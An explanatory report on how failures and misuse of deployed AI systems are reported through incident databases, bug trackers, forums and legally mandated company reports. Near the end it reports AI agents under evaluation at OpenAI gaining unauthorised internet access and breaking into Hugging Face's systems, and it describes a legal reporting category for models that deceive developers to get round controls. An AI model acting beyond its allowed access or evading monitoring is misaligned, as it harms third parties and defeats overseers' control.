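# Channels for reporting failures and misuse of deployed AI systems

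## What are the channels, and what makes a report reliable?

When an AI system in everyday use fails, or someone uses it to do harm, the people who notice first are often outside the company that built it. They may complain to customer service, fill in a form meant for security researchers, post on Reddit or call a journalist. Each of these is a *channel*, a way for a report to reach people who can check it or act on it. Some channels, such as the bug tracker, are decades old and serve all kinds of software. Public databases of AI incidents are much newer. One of the best known, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020.

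The *provider*, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, tests it for failures before release. The *deployer*, which uses the system in its own work or service, can watch its logs, but both still miss many failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yan and colleagues that humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, even though these services have staff assigned to monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues argue that when the effects are spread thinly over many people, providers and deployers may see nothing, and detection then depends on the people affected reporting them.

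### Incidents, near misses, flaws and misuse

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting form, defines an *incident* as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. It defines a *flaw* more broadly, as any condition or behaviour of the system that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy, written or unwritten, whether or not anyone has come to harm. A chatbot that will give out other customers' addresses if asked cleverly has a flaw from the day it goes live, and an incident occurs when somebody gets an address.

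A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The meaning of *hazard* varies between sources. Longpre and colleagues use it for a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) treats "vulnerability" as the security profession's name for the same thing. But in *Name it to tame it*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines a hazard as an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to harm. Two tallies of "hazards" may therefore cover different things.

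A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, but the OECD and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" do not. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses only if something outside the system prevented the harm, as Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. For example, an event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Reserving "incident" for events that caused harm avoids most of the confusion between the two terms.

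*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break rules. The system may work exactly as designed, as when a fraudster clones a voice, so there may be no bug to fix. Reports about attacks also need different information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) contrasts safety reporting, which concerns harm an AI system does to people outside it, with security reporting, which traditionally assumes an attacker, a vulnerability and a victim who operates the system.

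### One chatbot, several reports

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A customer, Dana, asks the chatbot on a furniture shop's website how long she would have to return a sofa, and it tells her 60 days. The shop's actual limit is 14 days. Dana buys the sofa for $900 and tries to return it in the fifth week, but the shop refuses.

Dana tells a local newspaper, which runs a story, and an editor at an incident database writes an entry based on it. A support agent at the shop files a ticket with the company that supplied the chatbot, attaching the transcript and a link to the real returns page. Another customer who got the same answer asks on a forum whether anyone has ever had a refund after two weeks. The newspaper story covers Dana's loss and the shop's refusal, but probably not which model was running. The ticket includes the transcript but doesn't mention the $900. The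 forum thread includes reports from other customers, some of whom got a different answer from the same chatbot.

A regulator would probably not hear about the sofa case, because it is unlikely to count as a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

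Small changes to the story would change its category. If a shop assistant warns Dana before she pays, it is a near miss. If Dana reads the answer and forgets about it, Atherton and McGregor would usually class it as an issue or a product error, so it would not be added to the database as an incident, even though the flaw is the same. If she coaxes the chatbot into promising 60 days so that she can show the shop the transcript, it is misuse.

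The channels in Dana's case, together with the report to an authority that nobody made, fall into four families.

| Channel | Who writes | Who reads | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident database | Volunteers and editors, mostly from news reports | Researchers, journalists, policymakers | Nobody directly; publicity may move the company or a regulator |
| Company's report to an authority | Provider or deployer | Regulator's staff | The regulator, and the company itself |
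| Bug tracker or flaw-reporting programme | Users, developers, security researchers | Maintainers, the provider's security team, sometimes a coordinating body | Whoever maintains the faulty part |
| Public question forum | Users | Other users, occasionally company staff | Other users, with workarounds; staff, if they see the thread |

Editors at the AI Incident Database group all sources about one event under a single numbered record, while another database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, collects and classifies news stories automatically. In a bug tracker such as GitHub Issues, people publicly file, discuss, assign and close reports of faults. A flaw-reporting programme gives outsiders a form or inbox for reporting flaws, and a *bug bounty* is a programme that pays for confirmed reports. Forums include Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, as well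 as Reddit and vendors' own community boards.

### Incentives, checks and form

These channels differ less in technology than in why people report, who checks their claims and against what evidence, and what form the reports take.

People report for different reasons. Dana wants her money back, the support agent wants the calls to stop, and a bounty hunter wants to be paid. A company that reports to a regulator wants to stay out of trouble, but the same motive can keep a company from reporting. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries including aviation and nuclear power, note that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability. Fear of a fine keeps people from volunteering information that others could learn from. Databases offer weaker incentives. The AI Incident Database publishes a leaderboard of submitters, and Wei and Heim say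 most of its top contributors come from civil society.

How a report is checked depends on the channel. Atherton and McGregor state that their database collects publicly documented allegations and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim, so an editor mainly checks whether the source supports the entry. An engineer with a ticket looks for a *reproducer*, the inputs or steps that make the fault happen again, and runs it. On a forum, other users try the same thing and post their results.

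A report's format affects what information it preserves and how easily others can check it. A news story keeps the order of events and the motives but tends to lose version numbers. A form can require the version number but has no field for details that nobody thought to ask about. A forum thread keeps disagreements and corrections visible, but the right answer can be hard to find among the wrong ones. Transcripts are easier to check than anecdotes because an engineer can rerun them.

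### Five meanings of "reliable"

Calling a report reliable can mean that its claim is true, that it identifies the cause, that the record is complete, that the reports as a group are representative of what happened, or that it arrives in time. People in public health have worked on most of these problems for longer than people in AI have. In 2001 the CDC, the US disease-control agency, published guidance on evaluating disease surveillance. Its list of attributes covers all of these except cause, and an engineer can do little without knowing the cause.

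Two of the CDC's measures are fractions. Suppose the shop's chatbot gave the 60-day answer to 400 customers, and 50 people complain, of whom 40 remember correctly and 10 have misread something. *Predictive value positive* is the share of reports that are true, which is 40/50, or 80%. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that anyone reported, which is 40/400, or 10%. Raising sensitivity can lower predictive value positive, because a shop that urges customers to come forward will hear of more real cases and probably receive more mistaken reports.

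The CDC advises that a reporting system with low sensitivity can still be used to track trends, as long as the sensitivity stays constant. But one newspaper story about the sofa could double the complaints without the chatbot getting any worse. The 40 people who complained also may not resemble the 360 who didn't. Someone who lost $15 on a lamp usually doesn't complain, so the average loss among those who complained is higher than the average across all 400.

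To measure how complete a record is, the CDC suggests counting its blank and "unknown" fields. How soon a report must arrive depends on what the reader wants to do with it. The CDC's example is shigellosis, a contagious gut infection. In one surveillance system, health officials typically learned of a case 11 days after symptoms began, by which time the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people. For the furniture shop, a report is timely if it arrives before the next customer relies on the answer.

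Dana's newspaper story could be true but appear two months late and not explain the cause. The ticket might lead an engineer to the cause within a day (for example, that the chatbot had picked up a supplier's warranty terms) without showing whether the answer misled four people or four hundred. Real reports can also have some of these qualities and lack others.

In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket's date of issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. The fullest account is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot on 5 February 2023. Three days later, a representative admitted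 the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not settle, and the tribunal ruled on 14 February 2024, fifteen months after the conversation. The decision is strong evidence of what the chatbot displayed, because it rests on a screenshot and on emails from a company that had reason to dispute it. It does not establish why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal did not need any to find that the airline had failed to take reasonable care.

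Later accounts can easily obscure that gap. OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), an AI-generated entry in its monitor, attributes the loss to the system's "malfunction", though the tribunal did not know whether the chatbot was accurately repeating outdated text. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* is more cautious, using "reportedly" and "allegedly". Its date is that of the conversation, November 2022, which is sensible, but the attached news reports are from 2024 and 2025. Anyone who sorts the database by incident date may therefore think the public could have known much sooner than it did.

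In April 2025, the AI coding assistant Cursor began logging users out when they switched devices, and a support bot signing itself "Sam" explained this with a login policy that did not exist (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). The story broke on Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where users first took the bot's email as confirmation of a real change and several announced that they were cancelling. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian news site, a company representative corrected the claim on Reddit three hours later. Moffatt, who complained to an airline in private, took three months to get the same result, but the public posts initially spread a false belief. They are also becoming harder to check, as eWeek's coverage already described the Reddit post as deleted. The AI Incident Database's entry under *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* is dated 19 April,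 the day Goldman's article appeared, although the posts came earlier that week.

### Why AI failures are hard to pin down

An engineer can usually hope to reproduce a fault in ordinary software by giving the same version the same input, but that hope is weaker with a hosted language model. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, and at zero the model should always take the most likely one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains why answers from hosted models vary even then. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order can change with the number of other requests the server is processing. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally likely words the model chooses. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that such differences can grow over a long answer until the facts in it change.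 *Causal Agent Replay* also observes that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed does replay exactly, but a furniture shop's customers don't have that setup.

If the chatbot invents the 60-day rule in one conversation out of 50, and each try is independent, an engineer who repeats Dana's question ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of never seeing the error. "Could not reproduce" is therefore weak evidence that Dana was wrong. The engineer would need 149 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

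The system may also have changed since she asked. During the research for *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of machine translation, the model behind a commercial service began to behave differently even though the code, parameters and prompts stayed the same. Average output fell from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of 300 outputs came back empty, because the model had started using its word allowance for reasoning. Providers offer some protection. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) quotes OpenAI's assurance that it does not make changes that affect the outputs of a "pinned" model version. But pinning fixes only the model, and other parts of the product can still change.

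Longpre and colleagues report that to fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it and the location, but most forms collect only the model's name. Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, show why these details matter. In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that it had got worse, but their symptoms differed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, none of them in the programming interface that developers use to reach the models directly. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026). One change, which Willison (2026) singled out, was meant to clear the assistant's older reasoning once, when a user returned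 to a session after an hour's break. A bug cleared it at every turn instead, which made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive. No single user could have worked out what was wrong.

People can also disagree about whether an output is a failure. Dana's shop had a returns page, so anyone could check the chatbot's answer against the rule. Most chatbot output can't be checked this way. For example, nobody has written down how blunt the chatbot should be with a bereaved customer, or how readily it should agree with a mistaken one. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is a reportable flaw involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior", which other people may dispute. An engineer can therefore reproduce the output a customer reported and still close the ticket, judging that the system is working as intended.

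## How do public incident databases gather and check their records?

Editors at a public incident database can rarely reproduce a failure, so they work from published accounts. For each one, they decide whether it describes a harmful event, whether the database already covers that event, and how to summarise it for readers unfamiliar with the event.

The AI Incident Database took its purpose from aviation. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that companies kept repeating mistakes with AI because, unlike commercial aviation, they had built no collective memory of failures. The database then held just over 1,000 news articles and other documents. In September 2026, its home page showed document numbers up to 7977 and incident numbers up to 1697, though the true totals may be a little lower because editors merge duplicates. Atherton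 (2026) counted 148 new incidents from May to July, or about 11 a week.

### From news story to numbered incident

Anyone can submit a source. Suppose a reader of Dana's local newspaper submits the story about the sofa. The form has fields for the link, title, author, publication date and full text, and the reader can also suggest a date for the event. Editors call the article a *report*, and one incident can have many reports. McGregor's early example was the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which had 18 reports under incident number 3. People disagreed about how much the technology and human factors were each to blame, and keeping several accounts preserved that disagreement.

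An editor first searches the existing incidents for the company, the system, the place and any distinctive phrases. If the sofa incident is already in the database, the editor adds the article to that record. The editor would also add a later lawsuit or refund there, as a further stage of the same event.

If the event is new, the editor works through five questions that Atherton and McGregor set out:

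1. Is there a specific event, as opposed to a general risk or trend?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Did somebody suffer harm, or come credibly close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The third question is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Dana relied on the chatbot's 60-day figure, so the sofa case passes. The fourth question excludes ordinary inconvenience. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline don't count as an incident, but an outage that interrupts emergency care does. Similarly, the editor normally leaves out a false legal citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft, but includes one that appears in a court filing.

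The editor then writes a cautiously worded title and a description of about 500 characters. Four more fields cover the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. In Dana's case, the shop is the deployer. The editor would name a company as the developer only if the newspaper had identified the chatbot's supplier, because Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer that a company is the developer just because its products are common.

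Classification comes last and has reached only part of the collection. Outside groups can apply their own sets of categories, or *taxonomies*. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, focuses on harm. Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. Another taxonomy, Goals, Methods, and Failures, focuses on technical causes. When the database held just over 750 incidents, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted 214 with a CSET classification and 188 with a technical one. A separate tracker at MIT now classifies the incidents with language models because human review has become "increasingly impractical" at this volume, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

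### AIAAIC and the OECD monitor

AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public-interest initiative, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. Its intake rules still resemble those of a project about reputation. AIAAIC invites controversies as well as incidents through its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and particularly wants cases with demonstrable harm or in which secrecy contributed to a backlash. Submitters must give their real names, the organisation responsible and links to trusted coverage, but they can leave out the name of the technology. Reviewers then check each submission against AIAAIC's own criteria.

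The OECD's monitor uses software for this selection. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps as they stood in 2025. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into "events". A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. Finally, the software picks three articles based on how highly their outlets rank in their own countries, and another model uses them to write the title, summary, severity and other details.

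About 1,000 AI-related events a day go into this process. The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards come out each day, about 10 and about 30. It says it does not independently verify the news reports, but it does publish the model's reasoning for each label. For example, the model labelled an entry about Anthropic's warning of existential risks from its AI as a hazard, on the grounds that the article described a credible future harm but no actual one.

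The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to form a separate event. If the furniture shop refunds Dana a month after the first story, an editor at the AI Incident Database should add the news to the existing incident, while the OECD's software may record it as a new event.

The automated method collects far more entries. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) drew 7,027 entries from the OECD's automated monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database.

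### Incidents, issues and variants

Two years after the AI Incident Database opened, its review queue had filled with submissions that described a danger but no harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) cites as examples an article that reported China had developed an AI "prosecutor" and another that reported small changes to street signs could fool machine-learning systems. The editors wanted to keep such material, so they created a second category, the *issue*, for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. Readers can search issues and incidents together. Paeth and colleagues plan to align issues with the OECD's "hazards".

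The editors also had the opposite problem of too many nearly identical events. If 40 customers lose money because of the furniture shop's chatbot, 40 full entries would add little. A *variant* is a distinct event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and harm. McGregor and colleagues hoped to collect variants into large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use as safety tests.

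That plan needs information that news stories often lack. Paeth and colleagues give the example of investigations of Tesla crashes, where reports group many accidents without the technical details needed to distinguish them. An editor who doesn't know the system or the mechanism can't tell whether two crashes are variants, so Atherton and McGregor recommend the looser label "related incident" in such cases. Newspapers are also unlikely to print the exact words a customer typed, which a tester would want most.

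### Who contributes, and what they can check

Journalists want stories that sell, and advocates want evidence for the rules they favour. The volunteers who maintain the records often care about preventing harm. Kate Perkins, who works on responsible AI, started submitting reports to the AI Incident Database after reading about it in *Wired* in 2021, and later became an editor. She told the database that finding out when the harm first occurred and who developed the system can take a long time.

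A few people do much of this work. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024, including 149 submitted by Daniel Atherton. The interests of a few people can therefore shape the collection. Atherton makes the same point about the summer 2026 batch, which included a cluster of incidents from Kosovo, and explains that such clusters can result from how editors search.

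The company involved in an incident usually doesn't contribute to the record. It has no duty to, and an entry mostly gives its failure more publicity. The AI Incident Database does accept company responses, such as Facebook's account of how a group called The BL had used its services to manipulate people. Facebook described how it contained the operation but, according to the database, gave no details on preventing a recurrence.

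Atherton and McGregor rank court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures as the best sources, followed by independent journalism and then first-hand social media posts. Editors compare the submitted text with the source and confirm that the source attributes the harm to AI. A detection tool's result may not be enough to confirm a suspected deepfake. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI played a part, editors revise or remove the record. These checks protect readers against an editor misreading a source, but much less against errors in the source itself, because editors rarely see the logs or know which version of a model was running.

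Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the database's editors, distinguish facts that are unavailable to editors from facts that nobody can recover. A company may know its model's configuration and keep it private. It may also not have logged the relevant conversation, or somebody may have destroyed the logs. The cause can stay uncertain even with good logs, because whether the AI system caused the harm depends on what would have happened without it.

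The extent of harm can be hard to establish, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the decision process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Editors also had to decide whether to record the whole scandal as one incident or each family's case as a separate one.

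Another difficult case is Incident 348, in which YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to the users who were already most sceptical of the result. No particular viewer was clearly harmed. Any harm was to public debate, and there is no agreed way to rate its severity. The editors included the case anyway, though Paeth and colleagues say that incidents of this kind are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. A single numbered incident can therefore involve one misled shopper, a national scandal or a possible effect on an entire electorate.

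### One record and its gaps

Incident 1695 is a case that the Australian broadcaster ABC reported in August 2026. A patient had agreed to let an *AI scribe*, software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the notes, record a first visit to a urologist. The notes it drafted included a false claim that the patient used psychedelic mushrooms.

The title and the article establish where the error happened, what it was and whom it hurt. The article also reports that the patient consented to avoid being "that annoying patient" who takes up more of the doctor's time. A clinic could learn from this detail about how it asks for consent, but a bug report would probably leave it out.

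An engineer would need other evidence, starting with the audio, the raw transcript and the product version. If the transcript mentioned mushrooms, the speech recognition probably got a word wrong. If the transcript was correct, the model that turns it into notes probably introduced the claim, which would require a different fix. It would also help to know whether the doctor read the notes before saving them. Most of this evidence is confidential medical data, so even a diligent editor couldn't publish it.

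In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC had fields for the application's version, the cause or the severity. The AI Incident Database's current "implicated systems" field can hold a product's name, but Atherton and McGregor warn that products with the same name in 2022 and 2026 may be technically quite different.

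### Do developers use the records?

McGregor's founding paper describes several hypothetical users. A product manager planning a recommender system for children finds the incident in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and adds requirements to prevent a similar one. An engineer working on a self-driving car reads that a camera system in China shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus, and adds pictures of people to the car's safety tests.

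These stories are hypothetical, and most evidence of actual use concerns other professions. Before the launch, accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, research institutes and academics had asked McGregor to collaborate. Technology companies did initially help fund the project through the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and non-profits together. Paeth and colleagues have since advised corporations and governments that want their own incident databases. The AI Incident Database has also announced a one-year partnership trial with firms that help other companies manage risk and comply with rules. According to MIT, results from its tracker have appeared in the 2026 *World Disasters Report* and in *Time* magazine. These accounts include no example of a developer changing a product because of an entry.

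There is some evidence that well-known failures keep happening. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court fined two lawyers and their firm for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Atherton and McGregor now treat AI-generated legal errors as a recurring type of incident, and the title they offer as an example concerns a bankruptcy motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed after lawyers had received plenty of warning. But nobody counts the lawyers who read about such cases and checked their citations, so the repeats don't prove that the records are useless.

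McGregor notes that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and gives part of the credit to the systematic study of accidents. The comparison with aviation is also limited, because the aviation database combines flight logs with the findings of expert investigators, while the AI Incident Database copied the archive but had no investigators to supply it with findings.

### What organisations reportedly did next

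Even if developers don't read the databases, the entries might show how organisations react when their systems fail. Popchanovska and colleagues took one news article for each of their 9,705 entries and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, list every response the article mentioned. The model found at least one response in 6,902 entries, then sorted the responses into 32 types.

Investigations were the most common type in all three databases, appearing in 30% to 43% of the classified entries. Lawsuits and action by police, courts or regulators together appeared in a third to 45%. Explicit denial or avoidance appeared in only 3% to 4%, but Popchanovska and colleagues think the real share is higher, because a company's silence seldom leads to an article.

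One event can produce several responses. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and said it believed it complied with the law. Popchanovska and colleagues classify the order and the block as attempts to control the risk. They put OpenAI's statement in a separate group, for responses that address blame and reputation without changing the system.

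The study covers only what became public. It is good evidence of how organisations and authorities respond in public, but weak evidence of whether anyone repaired the fault. Companies usually keep engineering fixes such as retraining and new monitoring private, while lawsuits make news, and Popchanovska and colleagues didn't check whether the announced measures took place or worked. They also used only the first article linked to each entry, so they probably missed many later responses. Their extraction was fairly accurate: in a sample of 100 articles, a second language model rated 325 of 375 extracted statements (87%) as faithful to the source. Most of the errors came from dropping a word such as "allegedly".

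### The dispute over classification

Agarwal and Nene mainly criticise the databases for being inconsistent about what they include. They found AIAAIC entries about smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft one, neither of which was caused by an AI application. When they compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, they found only six fields in common. They also argue that people classify harms differently depending on their experience and understanding, and they recommend regular audits. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* adds that conflicting definitions make comparable research across the databases difficult.

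The data centre entries are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look, because AIAAIC openly collects controversies "relating to" AI, and smog from an AI company's data centre can reasonably count as one. Atherton and McGregor would exclude it because they require the AI system itself to have helped cause the harm. Even if each database follows its own rules, a researcher who adds up their entries will be counting different kinds of things.

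The criticism of individual judgement has better support. Popchanovska and colleagues tested their own categories by having two people label the same 300 entries under the same instructions. The two chose identical labels for only 81 entries (27%). Exact agreement is a strict standard when an entry can have up to five labels, but even counted label by label, the two agreed on just 66% of the labels that either had used. The language model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other.

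Paeth and colleagues accept that annotators disagree. CSET repeatedly revised its definitions and examples, which reduced the differences but couldn't remove them, because annotators draw on their own cultural and personal experience. The editors therefore record the uncertainty. In the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, an annotator marks a cause as known or only potential, and keeps the relevant passage from the source and the reasoning. For the medical scribe, an annotator could record "misheard speech" as a potential cause, and a later editor could change it to known if the clinic released findings that confirmed it. Paeth and colleagues add that similar uncertainty has never stopped people from reporting incidents in aviation or cybersecurity.

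This works well when an annotator is unsure and new facts may turn up. It helps less when two annotators are both sure but disagree, as they easily could about whether YouTube's recommendations harmed anyone.

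## Why do companies report their own failures, or stay silent?

The company that supplied the furniture shop's chatbot could answer most of the questions an editor at an incident database has to leave open. It has the conversation logs and the version history, and its engineers can rerun Dana's question. But if an engineer writes a memo concluding that the chatbot gave 400 customers the wrong returns policy, and a customer sues, the court can order the company to hand over the memo.

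McGregor started the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would add collections of their own, but after eight years this has not happened on the scale McGregor wanted. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives legal liability as the main reason companies don't share their incident records. Under tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, a plaintiff must establish a harm to win damages, and an incident record describes one. The legal risk to companies is also growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the result.

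Companies still collect complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without mentioning harm. The advice to companies is to gather incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. For example, the chatbot's supplier could require every answer about returns to quote the shop's current web page, without recording that anybody lost $900. That would fix this chatbot, but Dana would learn nothing from it, and neither would another supplier with the same fault.

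McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents. Governments already collect and share data on software vulnerabilities, and most people accept that this serves companies as well as the public. Collecting data on harmful products is politically harder because it can increase powerful companies' liabilities. McGregor would broaden the collection once governments have the capacity. The drawback is that failures without an attacker, such as Dana's, would have to wait.

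The argument comes from long experience of asking for these records, and it fits how companies behave. But McGregor doesn't measure how often companies stay silent because they fear a lawsuit, rather than because of embarrassment or the cost of investigating.

### What the law requires

A legal duty to report makes silence risky too. Under the EU AI Act, a company that breaks its reporting obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The European Commission has also tried to reassure companies by saying that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. That assurance doesn't by itself stop a claimant from using the facts in a report.

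| Law | Who reports | Threshold | Deadline | Are reports public? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread or very severe cases | No | Scheduled for August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No | Yes, since August 2025 |
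| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No reports due yet | No, starts 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 wouldn't cover Dana's chatbot even if the harm were worse. It covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a shop's returns assistant isn't one. The consulting firm RSM gave August 2026 as the start date for these reporting rules. Whether they apply to anyone in practice depends on the wider rules for high-risk systems, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone. According to the developer guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which is sensible because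 finding the cause of an AI failure can easily take longer than 15 days.

State laws in California, New York and Illinois require *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most powerful models, to report far less than the phrase "critical safety incident" suggests. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that all three states use the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

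A company may be unable to tell whether a model's behaviour was deceptive until it has investigated thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena object that the laws therefore make reporting conditional on information that reports should produce.

The reports can contain little detail. A New York report will include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. In California, nobody can obtain the reports through a public-records request, and the versions sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted, CalMatters (2025) reported. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it prevents other developers from learning from the reports unless the state passes the lessons on.

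California's reporting portal is also open to members of the public, who can report confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An employee or outside researcher can therefore tell the state about an incident a company has decided not to report.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The first serious test of these laws came from an internal evaluation at OpenAI rather than a product in public use. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

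OpenAI's report dates the agents' unauthorised internet access to June and July, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI, which had the fullest logs, disclosed its role on 21 July.

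OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary as far as the states were concerned. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's emergency services office said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had been less certain in July. They thought the incident arguably met some conditions of the fourth category but would probably not meet the last, because it caused limited financial harm and no injuries and fell far short of a catastrophe. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't tell whether a small number of reports means that few incidents qualify or that companies are ignoring the law.

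OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. The Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. They doubt that OpenAI had to report the breach, because it caused none of the harms in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. The duties in Article 55 also may not have applied yet. They begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it had never released, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report the breach, but warns that the Act may not cover future incidents.

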